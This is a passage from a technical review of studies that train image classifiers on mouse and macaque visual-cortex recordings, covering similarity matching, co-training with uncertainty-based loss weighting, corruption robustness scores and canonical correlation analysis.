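The gain also depended on the strength of the neural objective. In a separate set of runs, the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 32, using the similarity matrix from a single scan. Accuracy under noise was almost the same at 2 as at 0, then rose steadily as α increased. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came from an accidental difference between the two training programs. At an α of 2, the weights were already concentrated entirely on layer 5, so selecting a layer to match does little by itself, and the neural objective has to be strong enough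 to change that layer's features.

Researchers at Harvard later repeated the comparison in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, with seven training runs per condition. Networks trained on neural similarities were again more robust to Gaussian noise than the baseline. The researchers took their target similarities from the original neural predictor, averaged over six scans instead of eight, so this supports the training method but does not independently test the recordings.

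Li and colleagues expected other benefits, such as better transfer to new kinds of images and learning from fewer examples. They mention encouraging preliminary results on both but give no data in the paper.

### Why the controls also helped

The researchers also tried three substitute targets, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same: a shuffled neural similarity matrix, similarities from the VGG-19 layer that earlier work had found most similar to V1, and neural similarities from single presentations of the images to the mice. All three beat the baseline once the noise was visible, but none did as well as the predicted neural similarities. Under adversarial attack, the shuffled and VGG-19 targets also did better than the baseline and worse than the neural target.

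The shuffled matrix also helped, so some of the 30-point gain does not depend on what V1 encodes about particular photographs. The fair measure of the recordings' contribution is the gap between the real and shuffled targets, which is smaller than the gap between the real target and no target. The paper plots the controls' accuracy under noise without stating the values, so it is hard to work out exactly how much of the gain comes from the recordings.

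A shuffled target can still change a network's features in a systematic way. If the target for a pair is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and nothing in the photographs indicates which, the network's best answer is the average, 0, unless it memorises the pairs. The neural responses have had their mean subtracted, so the average similarity across the matrix is probably also near zero. The shuffled objective may therefore train the network to represent all photographs as about equally unlike one another. This could plausibly spread the images out in the network's early layers, so that noise has to move an image further before it resembles a different one. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

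How they shuffled the matrix also matters, but the paper does not describe it. If they swapped whole photographs, each image would have the wrong relations with the others, but those relations would still be mutually consistent. If they scrambled individual entries, the target might not describe any possible arrangement of images, and a network might fail to fit it for reasons unrelated to V1. Swapping whole photographs is therefore the fairer control.

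Matching the VGG-19 layer, which reportedly resembles V1, was less useful than matching the predicted responses of V1. This result is harder to interpret. V1 may have something the layer lacks. Alternatively, VGG-19's features may be sensitive to noise, as an ordinary classifier's often are, and the network trained to match them may have acquired some of that sensitivity.

The researchers report results for their controls only at an α of 20. The same α can affect training more with one target than with another, because targets with larger or less consistent similarities produce larger penalties. Running each control at its own best α would show whether the neural target is better or just better suited to an α of 20.

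Still, the real target worked better than the shuffled one with the same photographs and kind of training, so the relation between photographs and predicted responses did matter. Li and colleagues say they don't know which aspect of the neural representation is responsible, and they call this the most important question their work raises. They propose finding the patterns that most excite the trained networks' units, and checking whether a subset of the neurons gives the same benefit alone. If either approach revealed the cause, engineers could build it into a network directly, without needing the recordings.

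### Similarity matching compared with a linear readout

Li and colleagues could have trained the network to predict each neuron's response, using a linear readout from one of its layers. McClure and Kriegeskorte had avoided this kind of objective because it needs many extra weights. Li and colleagues objected instead that the readout can compensate for features that are unlike V1's.

For example, a layer has two features that each average zero over all photographs, and a neuron's response is their sum. One photograph has feature values (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). The readout gives both features a weight of 1 and correctly predicts responses of 2 and 0. The cosine similarity of the two photographs in this layer is 0.

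Now the network triples its first feature, so the photographs become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The readout cuts the first weight to a third and makes the same predictions as before, but the similarity of the photographs has risen from 0 to 0.8. Similarity matching penalises this change, while response prediction does not. The same holds for any stretching, squashing or mixing of the features that the readout can reverse.

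A readout can give a feature a weight of zero, so the network can keep features that have no counterpart in V1 and use them for classification. This could matter for robustness, because some of these features might depend on fine pixel patterns. Under similarity matching, every feature in the layer affects the similarities, so a strong feature that V1 lacks will usually cause a mismatch.

The argument is sound, but the advantage is smaller in practice than the algebra implies. Researchers usually penalise large readout weights, which makes the network less likely to shrink the features that the neurons depend on. The stricter constraint could also contribute to the small loss of clean accuracy, because it may force out of a layer features that a classifier needs but V1 lacks. Li and colleagues did not train a network with a readout, so they give a reason for their choice but no evidence that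 it works better.

Similarity matching leaves some properties of the features unconstrained too. Rotating all of a layer's feature vectors together preserves the angles between them, so the similarities stay the same. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a network can give one photograph a much longer feature vector than another without affecting the match.

Research on comparing representations gives further reasons to doubt both methods. Braun (2025) found analytically that two systems can compute differently even when a linear readout of one system's activity predicts the other's well, or when their responses have similar geometry. Conversely, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo, 2026) reports that two neural codes can be functionally equivalent without being rotations of each other. A similarity objective could therefore penalise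 a network that has the right information in a different arrangement.

### What matching similarities cannot guarantee

Copying the brain is meant to give a classifier the brain's way of generalising, but a close match on a set of photographs might not achieve that. *Can Functional Transfer Methods Capture Simple Inductive Biases?* (Nix, Shrinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the general idea with artificial teachers, whose properties are known. Two of the four researchers, Edgar Walker and Fabian Sinz, had also worked on the mouse study.

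They chose shift equivariance, one of the simplest properties a teacher can have. In a network with this property, moving an object across the image moves the network's features by a corresponding amount. Convolutional networks have it largely by design, because they apply the same filters at every position. The researchers tried to pass it on to networks without this design, using existing methods that train a student on a teacher's activity. These include knowledge distillation, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and McClure and Kriegeskorte's distance matching.

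The existing methods failed to transfer shift equivariance. Nix and colleagues also showed mathematically that methods based on representational similarity cannot guarantee that the intended equivariance transfers.

This can happen because the features are free to rotate. For example, a teacher might have four units in a row, each responding to a spot at one position, so that moving the spot one step to the right moves the activity one unit to the right. A student might have the same units in a scrambled order, so that spots at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 activate units 3, 1, 4 and 2. Every pair of images has the same similarity in the student as in the teacher, because different spots still activate different units. But moving the spot one step no longer moves the activity one unit in the same direction. A later layer that relies on neighbouring units representing neighbouring positions would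 fail, even though the similarity loss is zero.

The experiments suggest that replacing similarity matching with a tighter objective would not solve the problem shown in this example. Matching the teacher's representations directly removes the freedom to rotate them, but it still failed in cases where a new method, Orbit, succeeded. Orbit first learns how the teacher's features change when the input changes, then trains the student's features to change in the same way.

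*HARD*, a follow-up by Nix, Burg and Sinz (2023), gives figures for the same kind of test on handwritten digits. The teacher was a small convolutional network, and the student was a multilayer perceptron, which has no sliding filters and so no built-in tendency to treat a shifted digit like a centred one. Both were trained only on centred digits.

| Network | Accuracy on centred digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
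|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Student alone | 98.4% | 35.2% |
| Student with distillation | 98.6% | 40.3% |
| Student with Orbit | 98.8% | 95.2% |

With distillation, the student was almost as good as its teacher on centred digits. On shifted digits it closed only about 9% of the gap between them. These figures are for distillation, not similarity matching, but they show that agreement on the training images can be weak evidence about behaviour on other images. Distillation had similarly little effect when the student was a vision transformer, which also lacks the teacher's built-in treatment of shifts. *Knowledge Distillation for Teaching Symmetry Invariances* found the same kind of failure in four pairs of networks, each with a different invariance to transfer.

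Nix and colleagues trace the problem to the choice of inputs. In a toy experiment, they trained a student to copy a cosine wave from points that did not show that the wave repeats. The student matched the wave at those points but not between or beyond them. On the digits, they trained a second network to alter the images in ways that left the teacher's output unchanged but disrupted the student's. Adding these altered images to distillation raised the student's accuracy on shifted digits to 68.9%.

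None of this directly contradicts the mouse result. ResNet-18 is already convolutional, so it did not have to learn shift equivariance from the mouse data, and Li and colleagues measured resistance to noise. A method that cannot guarantee transfer may still achieve it in some cases. *Functional Transfer of Generalizing Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the same research group, reports both that joint training on macaque responses made a network generalise better and that established methods cannot reliably transfer even simple invariances between artificial networks.

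The work on equivariance weakens the argument that a network inherits robustness because the neural target constrains it tightly. The 5,000 photographs behind the target had no added noise, so the target specifies how similar two different photographs should be, but not how similar a photograph should be to a noisy copy of itself. Neither similarity matching nor response prediction would penalise a feature that is inactive on clean photographs but responds strongly to pixel noise. The improvement on noisy images must therefore come from the features a convolutional network tends to learn when it fits the target on clean photographs, and a different architecture could fit the same target with less robust features.

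Researchers could add noise to the photographs, run the clean and noisy versions through the neural predictor, and include each pair in the target similarity matrix. The network would then learn how much a noisy copy should differ from its original. But the predictor learned from clean photographs too, so its responses to noisy ones would be another extrapolation unless someone also recorded from mice viewing noisy images.

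## Predicting macaque V1 responses alongside classification

Safarani and colleagues trained one network to classify small photographs and to predict how 458 neurons in macaque V1 would respond to the same photographs. This directly tested the neural co-training hypothesis. Li and colleagues had rejected training their network to predict individual neurons because a readout can compensate for features unlike V1's.

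### One network with two outputs

The network is a variant of VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers in five groups, followed by three layers that produce the class scores. Both tasks share the first five convolutional layers, ending with conv-3-1, the first layer of the third group. Classification continues through the remaining 14 layers, while a separate readout uses conv-3-1's features to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, the readout learns one position in the feature maps and a weight for every feature at that position.

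The researchers chose conv-3-1 because Santiago Cadena and colleagues had found that it predicted macaque V1 better than any other layer of VGG-19. That finding came from a different set of recordings, from neurons with receptive fields 1 to 3 degrees from the centre of gaze. In a standard VGG-19, each unit in this layer takes input from a 24-by-24-pixel patch, which covers about 1.7 degrees of the monkey's visual field at the chosen resolution. In the mouse study, training determined which layer to match, and the result varied between runs. Fixing the layer in advance makes the macaque networks easier to compare with each other.

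The neural objective therefore directly shapes only 5 of the 19 layers. The other 14 learn from classification alone, using whatever features the shared layers supply.

In the main experiment, the neural targets were the neural predictor's responses to grayscale versions of the Tiny ImageNet training images. At each training step, the researchers added the gradients from the two tasks and updated the shared filters once.

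### How training balances the two losses

Classification uses a cross-entropy loss, and neural prediction uses mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and target responses. These losses are on different scales, so simply adding them would give an arbitrary balance between the two tasks. For example, doubling all the response values would quadruple the squared error without changing the task.

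Li and colleagues set the balance by hand with a fixed weight, α. Safarani and colleagues let training set it, using a method that Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017). It was meant for networks that label the objects in a scene and estimate their distance at the same time. The total loss is

L = L_CE / σ_c² + L_MSE / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

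L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and L_MSE is the mean squared error. Training adjusts the positive numbers σ_c and σ_n along with the filters. A larger σ reduces the weight of its task but increases its log term. Without the log terms, training could bring the total close to zero by making both σ values very large, without learning either task.

The neural part of the formula comes from assuming that each target equals the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_n. The target's negative log probability is then the squared error divided by 2σ_n², plus log σ_n, plus a constant. Noisier targets lead to a larger σ_n, which reduces the weight on their squared error.

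To find where each σ settles, hold the network fixed and set the slope of the total loss with respect to σ to zero. For neural prediction, the slope is

−L_MSE / σ_n³ + 1/σ_n

This is zero when σ_n² = L_MSE. The weighted loss is then L_MSE / (2L_MSE), or 1/2. For classification, the slope is

−2L_CE / σ_c³ + 1/σ_c

This is zero when σ_c² = 2L_CE, which again makes the weighted loss 1/2. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, derive the same two results. With a cross-entropy of 2.0 and a squared error of 0.5, the values are:

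| Task | Loss | σ² | Weight on the loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Neural prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 | 0.5 |

If the squared error later falls to 0.1, σ_n² also falls to 0.1. The weight rises to 5, and the weighted loss returns to 0.5. In effect, training rewards percentage improvements, so cutting the squared error by 10% counts as much as cutting the cross-entropy by 10%, whatever the units.

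Safarani and colleagues write that, by definition, the two losses contribute equally to learning. This is true of the weighted values once both σ have settled, but training changes the filters according to the slopes of the two terms, which can differ even when their values are equal. The σ values may also take a long time to settle. In one of Kirchdorfer and colleagues' experiments, task weights with poor starting values needed about 100 of the 400 passes through the data to recover. In their comparison on a set of street scenes, fixed weights chosen by trying many combinations did better than learned weights with one architecture and worse with two others.

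The statistical justification is also weaker here than in the original setting. Kendall and colleagues' formula for the classification term is an approximation that becomes exact only as σ_c approaches 1, but σ_c is 2 in the example above. The neural targets have no trial-to-trial noise, so σ_n measures how badly the network currently fits the predictor rather than how noisy the neurons are. Equal weighting is a sensible default, but the derivation doesn't show that it gives the best balance for robustness.

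### The Oracle and the other comparison networks

The study uses six networks. "MTL" in their names stands for multi-task learning, which here means training on classification and neural prediction together.

| Network | Images it learns to classify | Neural targets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Clean | None |
| Monkey Predictor | None | Recorded V1 responses |
| MTL-Monkey | Clean | Monkey Predictor's responses |
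| MTL-Shuffled | Clean | The same responses, assigned to the wrong images |
| Oracle | Clean and distorted | None |
| MTL-Oracle | Clean | Responses predicted from the Oracle's features |

MTL-Monkey is the network of interest, and the Monkey Predictor only supplies its targets. The Oracle estimates the best MTL-Monkey could do. Even ideal early layers might not make a network fully robust if its later layers were trained only on clean images.

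Safarani and colleagues built the Oracle in two stages. They first trained a whole network on an equal mixture of clean images and images with the same 14 corruptions later used for testing. An extra loss penalised differences between conv-3-1's outputs for differently corrupted versions of the same image, which pushed robustness into the early layers. They then froze the layers up to conv-3-1, reset the later ones to random values and trained those on clean images alone.

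The Oracle's early layers have an advantage that the rules of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark discourage. Its later layers have no such advantage, and neither do MTL-Monkey's. The result is an estimate of the ceiling, not a strict limit, because a different training method might produce better early layers.

The researchers used MTL-Oracle to test whether robustness can pass from one network to another through responses to clean images alone. They froze the Oracle, fitted a V1 readout to its conv-3-1 features, and used the combined model as the teacher for MTL-Oracle. MTL-Oracle did nearly as well as the Oracle on most corruptions.

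This result is surprising, because targets for clean images don't directly constrain how features respond to noise. A likely explanation is that the Oracle and the new network share an architecture. The easiest way for the new network to reproduce the Oracle's responses to clean images may be to learn similar features, which then behave similarly on distorted images. Safarani and colleagues treat MTL-Oracle as a realistic "upper bound" for co-training on V1. A brain and a convolutional network have much less in common than these two networks do, which is a good reason to expect co-training on V1 to fall short of that bound.

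### How the robustness score works

The test images are Tiny ImageNet's validation images with 14 of the 15 corruption types from ImageNet-C. Safarani and colleagues left out glass blur because it takes too long to compute. For each corruption, they averaged a network's accuracy over the five severities and over training runs, then divided it by the baseline's average accuracy on the same corruption. The robustness score is the mean of these ratios:

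score = (1/14) × Σ (network's accuracy on corruption c / baseline's accuracy on corruption c)

The score measures relative gains. If the baseline classifies 10% of images correctly under some corruption and another network classifies 12%, the ratio is 120%. A two-point rise from 40% to 42% gives only 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's original measure divides error rates instead, using AlexNet as the reference, so lower is better. The two kinds of ratio can give very different impressions of the same result:

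| Reference accuracy | New accuracy | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 105% | 97% |
| 10% | 12% | 120% | 98% |
| 2% | 3% | 150% | 99% |

The same gain in accuracy raises the accuracy ratio most on the corruptions where the baseline does worst. The last row is close to a real case. In the paper's plots, accuracy under defocus blur is about 1% to 3%, and random guessing among 200 classes would get 0.5%. A ratio of 150% on that corruption alone would add about 3.6 points to the overall score, even though both networks would misclassify nearly all such images.

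The overall score therefore measures accuracy relative to the baseline, not a gain in percentage points. If the baseline were 20% accurate on every corruption, a score of 118% would mean an average accuracy of 23.6%.

### Results on corrupted images

The paper's appendix gives clean accuracy for five of the networks and robustness scores for three of them:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
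|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.3% | 100% |
| MTL-Monkey | 46.3% | 118% |
| MTL-Shuffled | 44.7% | 98% |
| MTL-Oracle | 49.6% | Shown only in a plot |
| Oracle | 52.3% | Shown only in a plot |

The clean accuracies are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.6 points. The scores come from three runs each.

MTL-Monkey became more robust but lost three points of clean accuracy, so its gain on corrupted images can't come from being a better classifier in general. The Oracle classified clean images better than the baseline, and MTL-Oracle, which also had to predict 458 responses per image, matched the baseline, so neither robustness nor a second task seems to make this loss unavoidable. The loss more probably comes from what the shared layers must learn in order to predict these particular V1 targets.

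MTL-Shuffled did slightly worse than the baseline on corrupted images, and Safarani and colleagues conclude that shuffled targets gave no benefit. But MTL-Shuffled also had the lowest clean accuracy. If accuracy on corrupted images had fallen in proportion to clean accuracy, MTL-Shuffled would have scored about 91% and MTL-Monkey about 94%. MTL-Shuffled beat this estimate by about 7 points and MTL-Monkey by about 24. This rough adjustment suggests that shuffled targets may have made the network slightly less sensitive to corruption, as they did in the mouse study. Most of MTL-Monkey's advantage would still depend on matching responses to the right images.

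The shuffled control shows convincingly that co-training does more than add noise to the training process. But it can't rule out that any second task that depends on the images would help.

A closer comparison would repeat the MTL-Oracle procedure with the baseline as the teacher. Researchers would fit a readout from the baseline's conv-3-1 features to V1 and train a new network on the readout's predictions. These targets would be learnable and in the same format, but would come from a teacher with no special robustness. If the new network also scored well above 100%, much of the gain would come from an extra task that depends on the images, and less from V1.

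MTL-Monkey beat the baseline on 9 of the 14 corruptions. The improvements were mainly in the noise, blur and digital groups, and the weather group as a whole did not improve. Pixelation had the highest ratio and contrast the lowest. Co-training did not help on contrast, even though the digital group, which includes it, improved on average. Safarani and colleagues note that the networks Dapello, Marques and colleagues built with a hand-built V1 model were also weaker on weather than on other corruptions. They take this as support for their result, since two different ways of making early layers resemble V1 led to a similar pattern.

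According to the abstract, the network's robustness is often very close to the Oracle's. But the Oracle's robustness is itself limited, because its later layers learned only from clean images. Safarani and colleagues acknowledge that their networks remain far behind human vision.

They also argue that co-training has an advantage over training directly on distorted images. Direct training works well for the distortions it includes but often fails on others, and nobody can anticipate every distortion. Co-training needs no distorted images. The argument is reasonable, but the study does not test it, because it includes no network trained on one type of distortion and tested on the others. They cite work in which carefully calibrated noise during training improved robustness to other corruptions, so this comparison could go either way.

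### Networks that predict V1 better are more robust

If the neural data cause the robustness, networks that predict V1 more accurately should be more robust. To test this, Safarani and colleagues varied the ratio of neural to classification data, from one neural batch for every 15 classification batches to five neural batches for every classification batch. They trained five networks at each of 12 ratios, 60 in total, and measured how well each predicted the monkeys' real responses, not just the predictor's outputs.

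More accurate classifiers usually do better on corrupted images too, so the researchers fitted a linear regression that estimates robustness from both clean accuracy and V1 prediction. The coefficient for V1 prediction, which describes how robustness differs between networks with the same clean accuracy, was 54.72 (p < 0.0001). On the scales in the paper's plot, explaining another tenth of the variance in V1 responses is associated with about 5.5 more points on the robustness score. Clean accuracy was also a significant predictor.

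The same analysis of shuffled networks gave a coefficient of 0.26 for V1 prediction, with a p-value of 0.034. Safarani and colleagues emphasise that the coefficient for real data is two orders of magnitude larger. The difference is in the expected direction, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing how much V1 prediction varied among the shuffled networks.

A similar relation appears in networks not trained on neural data. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* compares 70 ImageNet networks with fMRI recordings from people. It measures each network's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on unusual images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. When the unusual images differed in texture, networks with higher effective robustness also matched early visual areas better. As with other comparisons between existing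 networks, some third property could explain both.

The macaque experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers varied the amount of neural training directly and kept the architecture fixed. But changing the batch ratio also changes how strongly the second task constrains the shared layers. A stronger constraint might improve V1 prediction and, separately, stop those layers from relying on fine pixel patterns. Keeping the ratio fixed and varying the quality of the targets, for example by fitting predictors to fewer recordings, would distinguish these effects. The reported p-values may also overstate certainty, since the 60 networks come from only 12 settings.

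### What the shared layers respond to

To investigate what co-training had changed, Safarani and colleagues reconstructed images from the features in conv-3-1. They passed a noisy photograph, x₀, through a network and recorded that layer's outputs, f(x₀). They then searched for an image, x, that reproduced these outputs as closely as possible within a limited budget of contrast:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² subject to ‖x‖ ≤ r

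Here ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image, and r is the maximum allowed. If r is large enough, the original photograph is a perfect solution. With a smaller r, contrast has to go where it affects the layer's outputs most, so the result shows which parts of the image the layer is sensitive to.

Near the original photograph, the reconstruction can be approximated by splitting the image into independent patterns, each with a sensitivity λ that measures how much it affects the layer. The reconstruction keeps a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of each pattern, where γ rises as the contrast budget shrinks. Suppose a photograph contains an object's edges and some noise, both with a strength of 10, and a layer has a sensitivity of 9 to the edges and 1 to the noise. If γ is 3, the reconstruction keeps the edges at a strength of 7.5 and the noise at 2.5. With the same contrast budget, a layer equally sensitive to both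 would keep each at about 5.6.

At a medium budget, reconstructions from MTL-Monkey, the Oracle and MTL-Oracle had less background noise than the baseline's and showed more of the photograph's content. Those from the Oracle and MTL-Oracle generally preserved as much of the original as possible, while MTL-Monkey's emphasised edges and object boundaries slightly more. These are judgements by eye from example images. A control for spatial frequency did not fully reproduce MTL-Monkey's reconstructions.

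The emphasis on boundaries led the researchers to the idea that co-training on V1 might make a network more sensitive to salient regions, the parts of a scene that stand out from their surroundings. This idea draws on a theory that V1 helps to direct gaze by marking such regions.

They tested this on 70 undistorted ImageNet photographs. DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, provided a saliency map for each one. The researchers ranked the pixels by predicted saliency and marked the top ones as salient until these accounted for 70% of the map's total. They then calculated ρ, the share of the image's squared contrast that fell in the salient region, for both the original and its reconstruction. Their measure is the increase in this share, divided by the largest increase possible:

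(ρ_reconstruction − ρ_original) / (1 − ρ_original)

For example, if the salient region holds 40% of the squared contrast in the original and 55% in the reconstruction, the measure is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

With small and medium budgets, MTL-Monkey's reconstructions concentrated more contrast in salient regions than the baseline's or the Oracle's. The differences shrank as the budget approached the full image's contrast, as expected, because every network can then reproduce the original.

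Safarani and colleagues call this analysis "purely correlational", and some of the difference in saliency could come from how they reconstructed the images. They used one optimisation method for the three MTL networks and another for the baseline and the Oracle, because different methods suited different networks. MTL-Shuffled would have been a better comparison for MTL-Monkey because it used the same method, but the saliency analysis did not include it.

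Sensitivity to edges might also be enough to explain the result. Salient regions often contain the boundaries of central objects, and V1 neurons respond strongly to edges, so a network could favour these regions without representing saliency itself. Robustness also doesn't seem to require this preference, since the Oracle is robust but emphasises salient regions less than MTL-Monkey does. Safarani and colleagues suggest that if the preference causes MTL-Monkey's robustness, the two networks may be robust for different reasons. Training a network to favour salient regions without neural data, then testing it on the same corruptions, could help show whether the preference causes robustness.

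## Classification accuracy gains from small macaque datasets

The neural objective lowered accuracy on clean images in both the mouse study and the macaque co-training study, but two other studies found that it raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-100. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained a network to match the similarities between images in macaque V1. Pirlot and colleagues later replaced the similarity objective with a more flexible one. The papers share two authors, Joel Zylberberg and Alona Fyshe, and both use the recordings from anaesthetised macaques, which cover far fewer images than the other two datasets. Both studies also found that random targets gave much of the same benefit.

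### Matching similarities for 270 photographs

Federer and colleagues used the 270 natural images from the recordings and left out the gratings. They count 392 neurons over the ten sessions, an average of 39 per session, whereas Pirlot and colleagues describe about 100 per session from the same experiment. For each pair of images, they calculated the cosine similarity between the population's responses, then averaged the similarity matrices across the ten sessions. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not subtract the average response first, which matters for their controls.

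Most of their experiments used CORnet-Z, a cut-down AlexNet with four convolutional blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. They applied the neural objective to the V1 block. In the larger VGG-16, they applied it to the third convolutional layer, which earlier work had found most similar to macaque V1. The loss is

L = λ Σ (S_V1 − S_CNN)² + L_CE

The sum runs over pairs of photographs, and L_CE is the cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. The researchers kept adjusting λ so that the similarity term stayed at a constant ratio, r, to the cross-entropy. A network that guesses evenly among 100 classes has a cross-entropy of 4.6, so with r at 0.1 the similarity term starts at about 0.46, and it falls to 0.2 when the cross-entropy falls to 2. If the mismatch halves while the cross-entropy stays the same, λ doubles, so the similarity term keeps its influence even when the network already matches V1 fairly well.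 With a fixed λ, that influence would fade. A fixed λ also gave lower accuracy.

The researchers trained CORnet-Z for 100 passes through CIFAR-100 but applied the neural objective only during the first ten. Applying it for all 100 gave a similar improvement. Accuracy was highest with r at 0.1 and fell at larger values, presumably because classification then had too little weight in training. When the researchers applied the V1 target to the V4 block instead, accuracy dropped slightly below the baseline, and at the IT block it dropped much further.

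The paper's appendix gives accuracies for three versions of CORnet-Z, each averaged over ten random starting points. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and ELU is an activation function that lets some negative values through instead of setting them to zero.

| Version of CORnet-Z | Baseline | With V1 target | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 46.5% | 49.7% | 3.2 points |
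| Adam | 49.2% | 50.1% | 0.9 points |
| Gradient descent, ELU | 41.8% | 47% | 5.2 points |

In the main version, the standard errors are 0.34 points for the baseline and 0.19 with the V1 target. Individual runs therefore varied by about 1.1 and 0.6 points, so chance differences in starting values do not explain a gain of 3.2 points. The paper reports that the ELU difference is not significant, yet it is about ten times its apparent standard error, so either the spread or the test is probably misreported. VGG-16 also improved significantly, but the paper shows its accuracy only in a plot.

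The Adam result weakens the case for the neural data. Switching to Adam without a neural objective raised the baseline by 2.7 points, more than four fifths of the gain from the V1 target under gradient descent. With Adam, adding the V1 target improved accuracy by less than a point. Much of the original gain may have come from compensating for a training procedure that suited the network badly.

Two other details could have inflated the gain. Federer and colleagues appear to have chosen r by comparing accuracy on the same test images used to report the result. They also describe centring the pixel values of the training images but leaving the test images unprocessed. If that description is literal, every network was tested on images with a different average brightness from its training images, and part of the advantage could be better tolerance of that shift.

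### Mislabelled training images

Federer and colleagues also tested the networks' robustness to wrong training labels. They shuffled the labels of 10% to 50% of the training images, keeping the number of images in each class the same, and left the test labels correct. A large network can memorise wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy on new images. This kind of robustness differs from robustness to image noise because the images are intact.

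The networks with the V1 target ended training with higher test accuracy than the baseline, and VGG-16 gave similar results. With 10% of the labels wrong, the networks with the V1 target also had a smaller gap between training loss and test loss, which suggests less memorisation. However, they were already more accurate when all the labels were correct, so test accuracy alone doesn't show whether the wrong labels reduced their accuracy less.

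Random targets with statistics like those of the neural data also improved accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong. One would expect this from a regulariser, which is any addition to training that discourages a network from fitting quirks of its training set. The baseline already used dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off units during training, but the researchers did not test whether more dropout or another standard regulariser would have helped as much.

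### What canonical correlation analysis measures

Pirlot and colleagues set out to get a larger gain from the same animals. They identified three faults in similarity matching:

- The objective compares a whole layer of the network with a small sample of neurons. These neurons cover only part of the visual field, so the objective penalises features that other, unrecorded neurons might have matched.
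- Cosine similarity can't capture a strongly nonlinear relation between the network's features and the neurons' responses.
- Every recorded neuron counts equally, however unreliable it is.

Pirlot and colleagues tried to solve all three with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method for finding what two sets of measurements have in common. Here one set, x, holds a layer's features for each image, and the other, y, holds the neurons' responses to the same image. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the features, aᵀx, and a weighted sum of the responses, bᵀy, that rise and fall together as closely as possible across images. It chooses the weights a and b to maximise their correlation:

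ρ = aᵀΣ_xy b / √(aᵀΣ_xx a × bᵀΣ_yy b)

Σ_xy contains the covariances between features and responses, Σ_xx those among the features, and Σ_yy those among the responses. Dividing by the square root makes the scale of each measurement irrelevant.

For example, suppose the strength of an edge, s, varies from image to image. A network has two features, s + n and n, where n is another image property that the recorded neurons don't encode. Two neurons respond with s + m and m, where m is noise that they share. If s, n and m are independent and equally variable, the first feature and the first neuron correlate at only 0.5. CCA gives each set the weights 1 and −1, which removes n from the features and m from the neural responses. Both differences equal s, so they correlate perfectly.

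CCA then finds another pair of weighted sums, which must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In the example, only n and m remain, and their correlation is 0. With more features and neurons, this step repeats for as many pairs as the researcher wants.

This deals with two of the faults, because unrecorded features and unreliable neurons can get weights near zero. *Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Andrew, Arora and colleagues, 2013) points out that noise in one set should drop out if it is unrelated to the other set. But the weighted sums are still linear. Suppose a feature equals 1 for an edge that is bright on the left, −1 for one that is bright on the right and 0 for no edge, while a neuron responds with 1 to either edge and 0 to none. If both kinds of edge are equally common, the correlation between the feature and the neuron's response is 0, even though the response is the feature's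 absolute value.

### The deep version and the joint loss

Deep CCA passes each set of measurements through its own neural network before computing correlations. One of these networks could learn to remove the sign in the example above, which would raise the correlation to 1. Andrew and colleagues tested the method on the left and right halves of handwritten digits. On new digits, the correlations of 50 pairs added up to 28.0 with ordinary CCA and 39.7 with deep CCA, out of a maximum of 50.

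Pirlot and colleagues attached deep CCA to CORnet-Z's V1 block. Each neural training step has four parts:

1. A batch of 50 images from the monkey experiment passes through the V1 block. A helper network with three layers of 1,024 units reduces the resulting features to ten numbers per image.
2. A second helper network does the same for the 800 numbers that summarise the monkeys' responses to each image.
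3. CCA finds ten pairs of weighted sums from the two sets of ten numbers and averages their correlations.
4. The gradient of this average adjusts both helper networks and the filters in the V1 block.

The classification images come from CIFAR-100, as before. The total loss is

L = λ L_DCCA + (1 − λ) L_CE

L_DCCA is the negative of the average of the ten correlations, so it falls from 0 towards −1 as the match improves. For example, with a λ of 0.5, an average correlation of 0.8 and a cross-entropy of 2.0, the total loss is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.6. For each pass through CIFAR-100, training cycles through the 956 monkey images 20 times, or roughly one neural batch per classification batch. The helper networks are not needed after training.

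### Higher accuracy and milder mistakes

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% for the baseline to 52.3% with λ at 0.5, averaged over five runs. Pirlot and colleagues compare this with 49.5% for the earlier similarity method, a figure they took from the earlier paper instead of retraining those networks. The comparison is not exact because the earlier study had a slightly lower baseline, used 270 images instead of 956, and applied its objective for only ten passes. Relative to each study's own baseline, the new method gained 4.9 points and the earlier one 3.2. On ResNet-50, a much stronger network, the new objective added only about half a point.

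CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 super-classes, such as small mammals. Super-class accuracy counts an answer as correct if it names any class in the right group, such as "hamster" for a mouse. This measure rose from 59% to 64.5%. Most of the increase came from a larger number of exactly correct answers. In the baseline, about 22% of errors named a class in the right group. If that share had not changed, super-class accuracy would have reached about 62.8%. The remaining 1.7 points came from the share rising to nearly 26%.

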